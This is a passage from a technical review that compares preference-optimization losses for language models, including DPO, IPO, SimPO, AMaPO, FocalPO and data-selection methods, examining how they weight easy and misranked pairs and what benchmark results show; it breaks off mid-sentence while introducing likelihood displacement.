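Their experiments are tiny. In one, the policy chose among three responses, with one parameter for each, and the data contained three preferences that put the responses in a consistent order. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put all the probability on the top response at every regularization strength, while IPO stayed near the reference when regularization was strong. They also warn about the opposite case, a response that never wins a comparison, which they expect to be much more common in real data. In a dataset with one pair per prompt, this is true of every rejected response.

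"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" argues that RLHF overfits less than DPO, despite sharing its objective, because reward models underfit in practice. Developers regularize reward models, which keeps the reward differences finite, so the penalty for leaving the reference model remains effective. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses this regularization.

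The argument doesn't explain why *easy* pairs in particular would cause damage. The infinite target comes from the certainty of the label, so it applies equally to a pair that the reference model misranks by 50 nats. It also describes the end point of training, which real runs may never approach. By the single-pair formula given earlier for the growth of the margin, reaching 3.3 takes between six and seven times as long as reaching 1.4. A language model also doesn't have a separate parameter for each response, so if a fifth of similar pairs carry the opposite label, their gradients hold the shared margin down. Overfitting of this kind needs enough training for the model to learn individual pairs. Im and colleagues measured their capability losses after a single pass over the data, which gives the model little opportunity to do that.

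Results from language models are mixed. In their TinyLlama experiments, Zhai and colleagues also had another model score helpfulness. DPO averaged 0.896, compared with 0.919 for a model with only supervised fine-tuning and 0.925 for IPO. But DPO's standard deviation over four runs was 0.041, larger than either gap. Deng and colleagues compared the two losses on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, each from two starting points. IPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 3 to 7 points below DPO's in all four settings. IPO's finite target evidently isn't enough to produce a better chat model.

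### Four cases

Deng and colleagues put the problem in the policy's own ranking instead of the label. They write many pairwise losses in a common form, which for the logistic ones is

$$L = -\log\sigma(r-\gamma)$$

Here $r$ is the score by which the policy favours the chosen response and $\gamma$ is a threshold. For DPO, $r$ is $\beta$ times the policy's log-probability gap and $\gamma$ is $\beta$ times the reference model's gap, so $r-\gamma$ is the reward margin. For SimPO, $r$ is $\beta$ times the per-token gap and $\gamma$ is the fixed target margin. The gradient weight $\sigma(\gamma-r)$ is above one half exactly when the score is below the threshold, which gives four cases:

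| Policy's ranking | Score | Gradient weight | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | at or above γ | 0.5 or less | ideal |
| Right | below γ | above 0.5 | "overfitting" |
| Wrong | at or above γ | 0.5 or less | "underfitting" |
| Wrong | below γ | above 0.5 | ideal |

The "overfitting-underfitting dilemma" is that a large threshold gives too much gradient to pairs the policy already ranks correctly, while a small one gives too little to misranked pairs. According to Deng and colleagues, DPO can give either kind of pair a large or small weight because its threshold comes from the reference model and may be positive or negative. SimPO always gives misranked pairs a large weight, but it also gives correctly ranked pairs a large weight until their score passes the target. In the extended version of their paper, Deng and colleagues find the same dilemma in IPO, whose threshold also includes the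 reference model's gap. By this definition, IPO is prone to overfitting, although Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues designed it to prevent that.

In this table, "overfitting" means a large gradient weight on a correctly ranked pair. Unlike the usual definition, this one does not refer to held-out data.

For DPO, the overfitting claim is also narrower than it sounds, because a correctly ranked pair falls into the overfitting case only if its reward margin is negative, meaning its lead has shrunk since training began. The pair from the earlier example that starts 20 nats ahead stays in the ideal case while its lead doubles. Most of the widening that Chen and colleagues observed on correctly ranked pairs would therefore count as ideal. Many small weights do add up, but the four cases classify one pair at a time and don't measure totals. Deng and colleagues call their analysis a static snapshot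 that doesn't cover the full course of training.

### Pairs the reference model gets wrong

Underfitting is a more serious problem for DPO. A pair that the reference model misranks is underfitted from the start and remains so until the policy ranks it correctly, provided its margin doesn't go negative. This is the premature satisfaction that Yuan and colleagues describe, and it can affect all of the roughly 45% of UltraFeedback pairs that even a SimPO-trained reference model misranks.

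HyPO, the method from Yuan and colleagues, strengthens the training signal only on misranked pairs, so it tests the underfitting half of the dilemma almost in isolation. On Llama-3-8B with supervised fine-tuning, the plain version of HyPO reached a length-adjusted win rate of 28.8% on AlpacaEval 2, against 24.3% for DPO. Adding a small supervised loss on the chosen response to DPO raised the win rate to only 26.1% and improved ranking accuracy by just 0.4 points, against 4.5 for HyPO, so keeping the chosen response's probability up was not a substitute for HyPO's change. The full version of HyPO reached 34.7%, but less than half of its lead over DPO comes from the change to misranked pairs, because it also uses a SimPO-trained reference model and requires an extra 10 nats of margin on every pair.

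It is less clear that HyPO worked by preventing an early fade. The run behind its gain in ranking accuracy used $\beta=0.01$, a tenth of the value in most of the examples above. At that setting, a pair that starts 20 nats behind still has a weight of 0.45 when the policy begins to rank it correctly, so the weight has barely faded. The deficit has to be around 100 nats for the weight to fall to 0.27 by that point. Length can easily produce a deficit of that size. At one nat per token, a chosen response with 100 more tokens than the rejected one starts 100 nats behind. HyPO may therefore have helped partly by pushing harder for long responses. Its raw win rate rose by 6.6 points and its length-adjusted win rate by 4.5, which is consistent with this explanation.

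### How AMaPO sets its margin

Deng and colleagues designed AMaPO to fix both halves of the dilemma. It starts from SimPO's score and adds a threshold that is recomputed for every pair at every step. Ideally, each pair's target would be the true difference in quality between its responses. A pair below its target would get that target as its threshold, and a pair above it would get zero.

Nobody knows the true targets, so AMaPO estimates a common one from the batch. With $\mu$ as the mean score in the batch and $s$ as the standard deviation, the first estimate of the threshold is

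$$g = \max\left(\frac{\mu - r}{s}\,\mu,\; 0\right)$$

The fraction measures how many standard deviations a pair falls below the batch average, and the second factor scales the result by the average itself. The final threshold is $\beta e^{g}$ if $g$ is positive and zero otherwise. The optimizer treats this threshold as a constant during the update, so the model can't lower its loss by changing it.

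The formula divides pairs at the batch average, although Deng and colleagues describe the result as a zero margin for correctly ranked pairs. A pair that the policy ranks correctly still gets an added margin if its score is between zero and the average. That margin is always more than $\beta$ because $e^{g}$ is greater than 1 whenever $g$ is positive. The next table shows this for an invented batch with a mean and standard deviation of 1, using an AMaPO $\beta$ of 3, the value for both Llama models. The last column gives SimPO's weight for the same score, with a target of 1.

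| Score | Policy's ranking | Added margin | AMaPO weight | SimPO weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | right | 0 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| 1.1 | right | 0 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| 0.9 | right | 3.3 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | right | 4.9 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| −1.0 | wrong | 22.2 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

The weight jumps from 0.25 to 0.92 as the score drops just below the average. The misranked pair gains little over SimPO, since its weight was already 0.88 and can't exceed 1. The biggest increases go to correctly ranked pairs with modest leads, the case described as overfitting in the dilemma. AMaPO does reduce the push on pairs with above-average leads.

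The formula also assumes that the batch average is positive. If it is negative, pairs above the average get the added margin instead of pairs below it. That could happen early in training, if the policy still ranks many pairs wrongly by a wide margin.

### Chat quality and answer length

Deng and colleagues tested AMaPO on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. In the "Base" settings, they gave the pretrained model supervised fine-tuning and then trained it on UltraFeedback pairs. In the "Instruct" settings, they began with the developer's released chat model and built the pairs from its own responses, as Meng and colleagues had done for SimPO. They tuned the learning rate and the main settings of each competing method. These are the length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

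| Setting | Before | DPO | SimPO | AMaPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B Base | 6.2% | 18.2% | 22.0% | 26.4% |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 26.0% | 40.3% | 44.7% | 46.1% |
| Mistral-7B Base | 8.4% | 15.1% | 21.5% | 24.3% |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 17.1% | 26.8% | 32.1% | 34.5% |

AMaPO is ahead of SimPO in every row, but without the length adjustment the two are nearly level. AMaPO's raw win rate is at most 1.1 points higher, and on Mistral Base it is slightly lower. Its answers were shorter in all four settings, by 11% on Llama Base. Most of its advantage over SimPO is therefore that it wins about as often with shorter answers. That is a real improvement, but it doesn't obviously come from better learning on misranked pairs.

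Deng and colleagues ran an ablation that bears more directly on easy pairs. They removed one component, the zero margin, and trained again, so pairs above the batch average received an added margin too. If pushing such pairs is harmful, results should get worse.

| Llama-3-8B model | Measure | Full AMaPO | Without the zero margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Length-adjusted win rate | 26.3% | 22.3% |
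| Base | Raw win rate | 21.4% | 21.1% |
| Base | Average answer length | 1,592 | 1,918 |
| Base | MT-Bench | 6.5 | 6.6 |
| Instruct | Length-adjusted win rate | 46.1% | 48.6% |
| Instruct | Raw win rate | 41.3% | 45.0% |
| Instruct | Average answer length | 1,776 | 1,828 |
| Instruct | MT-Bench | 7.2 | 6.7 |

On the Base model, the extra push on easy pairs made answers 20% longer and left the raw win rate almost unchanged, so the length adjustment accounts for nearly all of the drop in the length-adjusted win rate. On the Instruct model, the extra push improved both AlpacaEval 2 figures, but the score on MT-Bench, a two-turn chat test graded by GPT-4, fell by half a point. Deng and colleagues suggest that the model learns to write at length from the correctly ranked pairs, because the preferred responses in existing datasets tend to be longer. This harm is plausible but specific, and it gives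 little support to the broader idea that gradient on easy pairs is wasted.

In the same model families, putting more emphasis on hard pairs can also make results worse. AMaPO estimates its average more precisely from larger batches, and Deng and colleagues report that this amplifies the gradients of hard, misranked pairs. When they raised the batch size for the estimate from 16 to 64 on Llama Base, with the number of updates fixed, accuracy on hard comparisons rose from 24.5% to 25.8%, but the length-adjusted win rate fell from 27.9% to 22.1%. They attribute the drop to too much emphasis on hard pairs, which they say sharpens the model's probability distribution and damages its text.

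### Do the ranking tests measure overfitting?

The hard comparisons come from RM-Bench, which tests whether a model favours the better of two responses when their styles differ. The better response has the better style in the easy cases and the worse style in the hard ones. On Llama Base, DPO was right in 91.6% of the easy cases and 15.0% of the hard ones. AMaPO was right in 87.8% of the easy cases and 25.4% of the hard ones.

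Deng and colleagues interpret DPO's pattern as overfitting to simple pairs and underfitting to complex, misranked ones. But "easy" describes the style of the responses, and their results don't include how the models ranked these comparisons before preference training. A model that has learned to rank polished formatting higher would also score very well on the easy cases and far below chance on the hard ones. It could learn this from the labels, without any excess gradient on correctly ranked pairs. AMaPO's 25.4% on the hard cases is still far below the 50% expected from guessing.

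The results for α-DPO in the same comparison make it even harder to attribute AMaPO's ranking accuracy to how it allocates gradient. α-DPO slightly raises the target for pairs whose reward margin is already above average, which is roughly the opposite of AMaPO's adjustment. Yet its average RM-Bench accuracy was 58.4% on Mistral Base and 58.2% on Llama Base, against 58.1% and 58.6% for AMaPO. The two methods achieved practically the same ranking accuracy, although α-DPO's adjustment is too small to be a clean reversal of AMaPO's.

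Deng and colleagues tested this more directly by measuring ranking accuracy on four sets of UltraFeedback comparisons. The sets combine prompts from the training or validation data with responses from language models that did or didn't supply the training responses. When the responses came from models that did, every method scored 5 to 14 points higher on new prompts than on old ones, whereas overfitting would normally make accuracy lower on new prompts. This is probably because the sets with new prompts or new models pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one, and the wide label gap makes these pairs easier to rank.

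The three sets with these wide gaps can be compared with one another. With unfamiliar writers, accuracy on old and new prompts differed by less than 3 points for every method, so the models had memorized little about the prompts. Changing the writers affected accuracy much more. The next table shows the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, from familiar to unfamiliar writers on new prompts.

| Setting | DPO | SimPO | AMaPO |
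|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Base | 15.7 | 15.1 | 9.5 |
| Llama-3-8B Base | 16.0 | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 13.9 | 9.5 | 4.0 |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 21.2 | 2.5 | 2.2 |

This is the best evidence for the view. AMaPO's accuracy falls least in every setting, which suggests that it relies less on features specific to the models that wrote the training responses. Its advantage over SimPO is large for Mistral and negligible for Llama. DPO's results look less like overfitting, though. A model that overfits should do well when the prompts and the models writing the responses are those from the training data, but DPO also had by far the lowest accuracy there on the Base models (65% on Llama, against 78% for SimPO).

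### Reasoning benchmarks

None of this yet shows that easy pairs make a model less capable. Deng and colleagues ran nine tests of knowledge, reasoning, instruction-following and truthfulness, and AMaPO had the best average rank among seven methods in three of the four settings. It came first on Winogrande, the pronoun puzzles, in all four. But they list no scores for the models before preference training, so we can use their results to rank the methods, but not to tell whether any of them made a model less capable.

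The mathematics results count against the view. AMaPO scored 0.1 to 1.2 points below SimPO on MATH, a set of competition problems, in all four settings. These differences are small, and no method solved more than 9% of the problems. Deng and colleagues still suggest that a positive margin on correctly ranked pairs may help a model generate correct mathematics, although their dilemma implies the opposite. IPO, which has a finite target, ranked worst on average across the nine tests in every setting.

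Yuan and colleagues do report scores from before preference training. These are the results on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems:

| Setting | Before | DPO | SimPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Base | 34.6% | 31.5% | 35.0% | 31.8% |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 44.1% | 41.6% | 39.8% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3-8B Base | 50.3% | 54.7% | 50.4% | 49.7% |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 74.8% | 73.5% | 71.3% | 70.3% |

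In arithmetic, HyPO scored below the starting model in all four settings and below DPO in three. If neglect of misranked pairs had caused the drop in arithmetic, HyPO's stronger push on those pairs should have recovered some of it. These runs used the full version of HyPO, so the extra margin or the different reference model may have caused part of the decline. Averaged over all six tests in that evaluation, HyPO scored higher than the starting model in every setting, helped by large gains on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and on ARC's science questions.

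## The view that correctly ranked pairs are the useful ones

FocalPO modifies DPO in nearly the opposite way to AMaPO, by reducing the gradient from misranked pairs. Liu and colleagues adapted it from focal loss, a computer-vision method that gives more weight to the examples an object detector gets wrong, and reversed the weighting. They argue that because DPO seldom corrects misranked pairs, a model may learn more from pairs it already ranks correctly.

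### The FocalPO weight

Let $p=\sigma(m)$ be the probability, according to the implicit rewards, that the chosen response is the better one. DPO's loss is $-\log p$. FocalPO multiplies it by a small power of $p$:

$$L_{\text{FocalPO}} = -\,p^{g}\log p, \qquad g = 0.05$$

As the margin $m$ grows, $p$ changes at the rate $p(1-p)$. The product rule then gives the gradient weight:

$$-\frac{dL}{dm} = p^{g}(1-p) + g\,p^{g}(1-p)\log p = p^{g}\,(1-p)\,(1+g\log p)$$

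The middle factor, $1-p$, is the weight DPO gives a pair. The other two factors are below one whenever $p$ is below one, so FocalPO never gives a pair more weight than DPO does.

| Reward margin | DPO weight | FocalPO weight | FocalPO as a share of DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 58% |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 80% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 99% |

Liu and colleagues describe the curve as bell-shaped, with the highest weights near a margin of zero. But the formula puts the peak at about −2.2, where pairs are clearly misranked. A pair with a margin of −2 gets six times the weight of a pair with a margin of 2, compared with 7.4 times under DPO. FocalPO therefore still gives more weight to misranked pairs than to correctly ranked ones, but the difference is smaller than under DPO.

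Their first version of the loss favoured correct pairs more directly, by multiplying DPO's loss by $(1-p)^{-g}$, which grows as a pair becomes better separated. With $g=0.05$, this raises DPO's weight by about 6% at a margin of 2 and 22% at a margin of 5, and barely changes it at −2. But training with this version often produced undefined gradients, so they replaced the factor with $p^g$ as an approximation. Both versions give correct pairs relatively more weight, but the replacement does so only by reducing the weight of incorrect pairs.

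FocalPO weights a pair by its reward margin, not by whether the reference model ranks it correctly. The weight falls well below DPO's only if the margin turns negative, which means the gap in log-probability between the pair's responses has moved the wrong way since training began. This usually happens because updates for other pairs push the gap in that direction. FocalPO therefore mainly reduces the influence of pairs that conflict with the rest of the data, rather than pairs the reference model ranks incorrectly.

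### Results on chat and knowledge tests

Liu and colleagues trained a supervised fine-tuned Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of its own responses, scored by the reward model ArmoRM. Both runs made one pass over the data and used the same $g$. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts.

| Model | Measure | DPO | SimPO | FocalPO |
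|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | 48.2% | 53.7% | 54.7% |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2, raw | 47.5% | 47.5% | 49.8% |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | Arena-Hard | 33.1% | 33.8% | 34.6% |
| Mistral-7B Base | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | 20.6% | 21.5% | 22.5% |
| Mistral-7B Base | AlpacaEval 2, raw | 18.6% | 21.4% | 20.1% |
| Mistral-7B Base | Arena-Hard | 16.4% | 17.0% | 17.1% |

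FocalPO's one large gain over DPO is 6.5 points in the length-adjusted win rate on Llama. The raw win rate rose by only 2.3 points, so much of that gain probably comes from shorter answers, as it did for AMaPO. With AlpacaEval 2's 805 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a sampling error of up to about 1.8 points. FocalPO's length-adjusted lead over SimPO is smaller than this, at 1.0 point on each model.

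They also ran tests of knowledge and reasoning, with scores from before preference training:

| Test | Llama before | Llama DPO | Llama FocalPO | Mistral before | Mistral DPO | Mistral FocalPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 75.7 | 75.4 | 72.6 | 38.8 | 31.8 | 33.0 |
| MMLU (exam subjects) | 65.7 | 66.1 | 66.1 | 59.7 | 57.4 | 59.6 |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 75.9 | 74.7 | 74.7 | 77.9 | 76.7 | 78.6 |
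| ARC (science questions) | 58.3 | 61.3 | 63.0 | 54.9 | 58.3 | 61.4 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 51.7 | 56.3 | 59.7 | 43.0 | 53.1 | 55.0 |

On Mistral, FocalPO avoided nearly all of DPO's drop in MMLU score but only about a sixth of its drop in arithmetic. On Llama, DPO had hardly changed the arithmetic score, and FocalPO lowered it by three points. HyPO, the method from Yuan and colleagues that pushes harder on pairs the reference model misranks, scored slightly above DPO in arithmetic on Mistral Base and about three points below it on Llama Instruct. The two methods define misranked pairs differently, so they aren't exact opposites. But since changing the gradient for misranked pairs in either direction had such similar effects, it is hard to attribute the drop in arithmetic to too much or too little of that gradient.

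### Stressing one group or the other

Liu and colleagues also compared FocalPO with a loss that gives more weight to misranked pairs. This loss multiplies the DPO loss by $(1-p)^{g}$, as in the original focal loss, with $g=1$. It produced a worse model than DPO did, while FocalPO produced a better one. Liu and colleagues interpret the result as support for learning from correctly ranked pairs.

The two changes differ greatly in size, though. The misranked-pair loss has the weight

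$$(1-p)\,\big[(1-p) - p\log p\big]$$

which is 1.00 at a margin of −2 and 0.03 at a margin of 2. That is a ratio of about 36 to 1, where DPO has 7.4 to 1 and FocalPO 6 to 1. One arm of the comparison thus multiplied DPO's ratio by nearly five, and the other lowered it by a fifth. The misranked-pair loss also kept the learning rate used for FocalPO, which may not have suited it. A comparison with changes of equal size could have come out differently.

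The failed arm is, however, some evidence against the overfitting view. It differs from DPO mostly on separated pairs, whose weight it cuts by more than three quarters at a margin of 2. If the gradient on those pairs were mostly wasted or harmful, that cut should have helped, or at least done no damage.

In a follow-up, *DynamicFocalPO*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that a fixed factor is suboptimal because the model's capacity to learn changes during training. Their method starts by focusing on correctly ranked pairs and gradually brings in harder ones. It beat DPO and FocalPO on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, with the same two base models. This narrows Liu and colleagues' claim, since the schedule treats hard pairs as useful later in training. If correctness means a positive reward margin, as in FocalPO, the method also can't favor correctly ranked pairs until the margins begin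 to differ.

### Leaving out the difficult pairs

Developers can also emphasize easy pairs by removing the others from the dataset. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*. To measure difficulty, they split the preference data in half, trained a model with DPO on one half, and computed its DPO loss on each pair in the other half. They then swapped the halves and repeated the process. Using three random splits gave them six models and three loss values per pair. A pair counts as difficult if its average loss is high, meaning that what a model learns from the other pairs doesn't carry over to this one.

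Difficulty in this sense is fairly stable. Gao and colleagues trained four models of two to nine billion parameters on ten different subsets each, and recorded when the reward margin for each of 300 test pairs rose above 0.4 and stayed there. The pairs reached this point in a similar order across all 40 runs, and that order agreed closely with the order by held-out loss, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.93.

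They then compared three ways of training: on all pairs in random order, on all pairs from easy to difficult, and on only the easiest half or so in random order. Across four models and two datasets, results were better with the easy pairs and worsened when the difficult ones were introduced. Sorting the easy pairs made little difference, so the benefit came from leaving out the difficult pairs. The full method, Selective DPO, uses the easiest half of UltraFeedback. The table compares it on AlpacaEval 2 with DPO on all the pairs and with two remedies for bad labels.

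| Training | Mistral-7B, length-adjusted | Mistral-7B, raw | Llama-3-8B, length-adjusted | Llama-3-8B, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | 15.1% | 12.5% | 18.2% | 15.5% |
| DPO, suspect labels flipped | 15.4% | 13.1% | 19.1% | 15.9% |
| DPO, label smoothing | 15.2% | 12.7% | 17.7% | 14.8% |
| Selective DPO | 27.1% | 28.9% | 24.9% | 25.3% |

Selective DPO's gains over DPO are large, especially in the raw win rate, but length probably explains a good part of them. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that Selective DPO tends to favour longer responses. The selection itself could cause this, because a model that has learned from half the data that longer responses usually win will have a high loss on pairs where the shorter response won. Removing those pairs leaves a dataset in which length predicts the label even better.

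A later comparison by another group supports that suspicion. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested Selective DPO on Llama-3-8B with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Selective DPO had a higher raw win rate than DPO (30.4% compared with 16.8%) but a lower length-adjusted win rate (8.9% compared with 9.4%). Its adjusted rate was also lower than DPO's on Mistral. On Llama Instruct, its raw and adjusted rates were both below 4%, which looks more like a failed run than a fair measurement.

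### Selection by label gap

Pang and colleagues measured a pair's difficulty by its label gap, the difference between the dataset's ratings of the two responses. About half of the UltraFeedback pairs have ratings less than one point apart. They divided the pairs into three groups by gap, drew 5,000 from each, and trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on each sample. Win rates, both raw and length-adjusted, rose with the gap. With wide-gap pairs, training loss also fell faster, and reward accuracy and reward margins were higher.

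Image generators trained with DPO behave similarly. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization*, generated four images per prompt and scored them with a reward model. Training on only the pair with the widest gap for each prompt gave faster and better results than training on all six possible pairs, and training on the pair with the narrowest gap gave the slowest improvement. In their example, four images score 0.9, 0.1, 0.07 and 0.05. DPO treats the preference between the last two the same as the preference between the first two, although a difference of 0.02 may be just noise.

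Narrow-gap pairs turned out to be useful for supervised fine-tuning. Pang and colleagues' method, MixDPO, first trains with DPO on the pairs with wider gaps, then fine-tunes on only the chosen responses from the remaining pairs. With a cut-off of 0.5 rating points, 7,387 pairs went to the second stage. MixDPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 14.4%, compared with 9.4% for DPO, and its raw win rate was 36.7%, compared with 16.8%.

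In an ablation, Pang and colleagues kept the first stage fixed and changed only how they used the narrow-gap pairs. Supervised training on these pairs gave a notably better length-adjusted win rate than dropping them, without lowering the raw win rate much. This makes sense if the comparison in such a pair carries little information but the chosen response is still a good answer, because it hardly matters for supervised training which of two good answers the judge preferred.

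However, the method is sensitive to the cut-off. With a cut-off of one rating point, which moved 18,653 pairs to supervised training, the length-adjusted rate was 6.5%. With a cut-off of 1.5 points, which moved about half the dataset, it was 3.8%, about the same as before preference training. MixDPO also scored below DPO on Arena-Hard with Llama, 16.6% against 20.4%. The supervised stage therefore seems to help on one benchmark when it receives a small share of the pairs, but a large share can undo what DPO achieved.

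The selection experiments favour training on pairs with clear, learnable preferences, but they don't show that a loss should keep widening a pair's margin after separating the two responses. A pair with a wide label gap may start out badly misranked by the policy, and DPO gives it most of its gradient before its margin is large. None of these experiments varied how much gradient such a pair gets once it has a margin of 3.

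### Mislabelled, ambiguous or too hard

Easy pairs could be more useful only because the hard ones are mislabeled. Gao and colleagues tested this by flipping the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs in a smaller, cleaner dataset, Argilla's DPO-Mix-7k. Performance still dropped when training reached those pairs, so they concluded that label noise was not the main cause.

That test can only rule out the possibility that most of the difficult labels are wrong. If 30% of them were wrong, flipping every label would correct those but make the other 70% wrong, leaving more errors than before. The test also can't detect ambiguous pairs, because if raters would split evenly between two responses, flipping the label makes it no better.

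The selective corrections in the table above are a better test. Flipping the labels that the ArmoRM reward model selected raised the length-adjusted win rate by 0.3 points on Mistral and 0.9 on Llama. Smoothing the labels, assuming each is right with probability 0.6, had almost no effect. So errors that another reward model can detect explain little of the harm. Noise probably plays some part, though, because difficult pairs did more damage in UltraFeedback, which is known to contain mislabelled pairs, than in the cleaner dataset.

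Gao and colleagues' explanation is that difficult pairs exceed the model's capacity. They trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes on the cleaner dataset, ordered from easy to difficult, and estimated that the best share of the data to use was 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model and 81% for the 14-billion-parameter one. Wrong labels alone wouldn't obviously produce this trend, since they harm training at every model size. But the estimates are peaks of parabolas fitted to scattered win rates from a reward model, and they come from one model family.

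The difficult pairs in Gao and colleagues' study are hard to predict from other pairs, but that doesn't mean they exceed a model's "capacity" to fit them. In *Mind the Gap*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) tested three losses on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human comparisons, using a small set of added weights (a rank-8 LoRA adapter) and a required margin of 1. The final ranking accuracy was 71.6% with DPO's logistic loss, 94.5% with IPO's squared loss and 99.7% with a cubic hinge loss, whose weight grows with the square of the shortfall. A loss that puts far more emphasis on misranked pairs than DPO does can therefore get nearly all of them into the right order, even with few trainable weights. Because the human labels are so noisy, the 99.7% almost certainly includes a good deal of memorization.

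Near-synonymous responses are an extreme case. Mohri and Zhong prove that a low loss doesn't guarantee a correct ranking when every model in the class gives two responses nearly the same score. A model that scores them equally then has nearly the lowest possible loss but may still get the order wrong. Requiring a margin between the scores restores the guarantee, but a large margin forces the model to give very different scores to responses that mean the same thing. Their method, SA-DPO, therefore scales the required margin with the distance in meaning between the two responses.

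As a stress test, they built 100 pairs of responses with different wording and the same meaning. Over five runs, DPO's training loss stalled at 0.17, while SA-DPO's fell to 0.003. They call the first result a failure to converge and the second a success. But SA-DPO is meant to relax the separation of synonyms, and its final margin was about 6.3, nearly four times DPO's 1.7. Since neither response in a pair is better, DPO's smaller margin is arguably the more sensible result. It is also unclear why the results differed, because a required margin close to zero should make SA-DPO's loss almost the same as DPO's. The test measured only how well each loss fitted the labels, not text quality.

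Their results on ordinary data are more informative. On UltraFeedback with Llama-3-8B, they sorted the test pairs by the distance in meaning between the responses:

| Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct half | 76.6% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
| Similar half | 71.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| Most similar fifth | 59.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |

All three methods rank the most similar pairs least accurately, as expected if those labels carry the least information. SA-DPO's gain is largest on these pairs, at 11 points over DPO and 5 over SimPO, which requires the same margin for every pair. On a separate set of chat prompts, with Qwen2.5-7B models trained on the Argilla data, a ranking model ranked SA-DPO's answers above DPO's 58.5% of the time. Some hard pairs evidently contain preferences that a model can learn and apply to new examples, so dropping all of them loses information.

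### FocalPO against AMaPO

FocalPO's success seems to contradict AMaPO's, because FocalPO lowers the weight of misranked pairs and AMaPO raises it. Deng and colleagues cite FocalPO but don't test it. Comparing the weights side by side resolves part of the conflict. The AMaPO column uses the same invented batch as before, with a mean and standard deviation both equal to 1 and $\beta=3$.

| Margin, as each method defines it | DPO | FocalPO | AMaPO |
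|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Both methods give well-separated pairs nearly the plain logistic weight, so the claim that such pairs cause overfitting has little effect on how they are trained, and so does the claim that they deserve priority. The methods differ mainly on misranked pairs and on the modestly correct ones that AMaPO also weights heavily.

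Even there, the two methods often count different pairs as misranked. AMaPO's margin is the policy's gap in average log-probability per token, and FocalPO's is the change in the total log-probability gap since the reference model. Take a pair of equally long responses that the reference model misranked by 20 nats, and suppose DPO-style training with $\beta=0.1$ has halved the deficit. AMaPO counts the pair as misranked and gives it a weight near 1. FocalPO counts it as correct, with a margin of 1 and a weight of 0.26. A method could, without contradiction, give a large weight to a pair like this, where the reference model was wrong and training is making progress, and a small weight to a pair that keeps moving the wrong way. HyPO does something like the first, and FocalPO does the second.

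The published scores can't settle which method is better, because the experiments differ in too many other ways. These are the length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 from the two studies:

| | Llama Instruct, Deng and colleagues | Llama Instruct, Liu and colleagues | Mistral Base, Deng and colleagues | Mistral Base, Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.3% | 48.2% | 15.1% | 20.6% |
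| SimPO | 44.7% | 53.7% | 21.5% | 21.5% |
| The study's own method | 46.1% | 54.7% | 24.3% | 22.5% |

On Llama Instruct, DPO's score differs by 7.9 points between the two studies, which is more than either new method gained over it. The most likely reason is that they used different training pairs. Deng and colleagues had a small ranking model called PairRM choose the best and worst responses, while Liu and colleagues used pairs scored by ArmoRM. The choice of scorer may therefore matter more than the choice between these losses. Mistral Base is the closer comparison, since both studies used UltraFeedback and SimPO has the same score in both. There, AMaPO scores 2.8 points above SimPO and FocalPO scores 1.0 point above it, but AMaPO also normalizes for length and drops the reference model, so the difference can't be attributed to its treatment of misranked pairs.

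## The view that the damage comes from where probability moves

The previous two views differ on which pairs should get the gradient, while a third concerns what that gradient does to the rest of the model's probabilities. DPO's loss depends only on the difference between two log-probabilities, so it can improve while both of them fall. Suppose training lowers a chosen response from −60 to −65 nats and the rejected one from −50 to −70. At $\beta=0.1$, the reward margin rises from 0 to 1.5 and the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.20, yet the chosen response is now about 150 times less likely. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, so other responses have gained what these two lost, and no term in the loss controls which ones.

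Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They define it as occurring in a training run when both the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses fall, and they define it the same way for a single pair. Displacement is *benign* if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, perhaps because they give the same answer in different words. It is *catastrophic* if the responses that gain probability are much worse.

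### Entangled gradients

Whether the chosen response rises or falls depends on how much its gradient overlaps with that of the rejected response. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, work this out for one small DPO step on one pair. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. To a first approximation, the step changes the log-probabilities by

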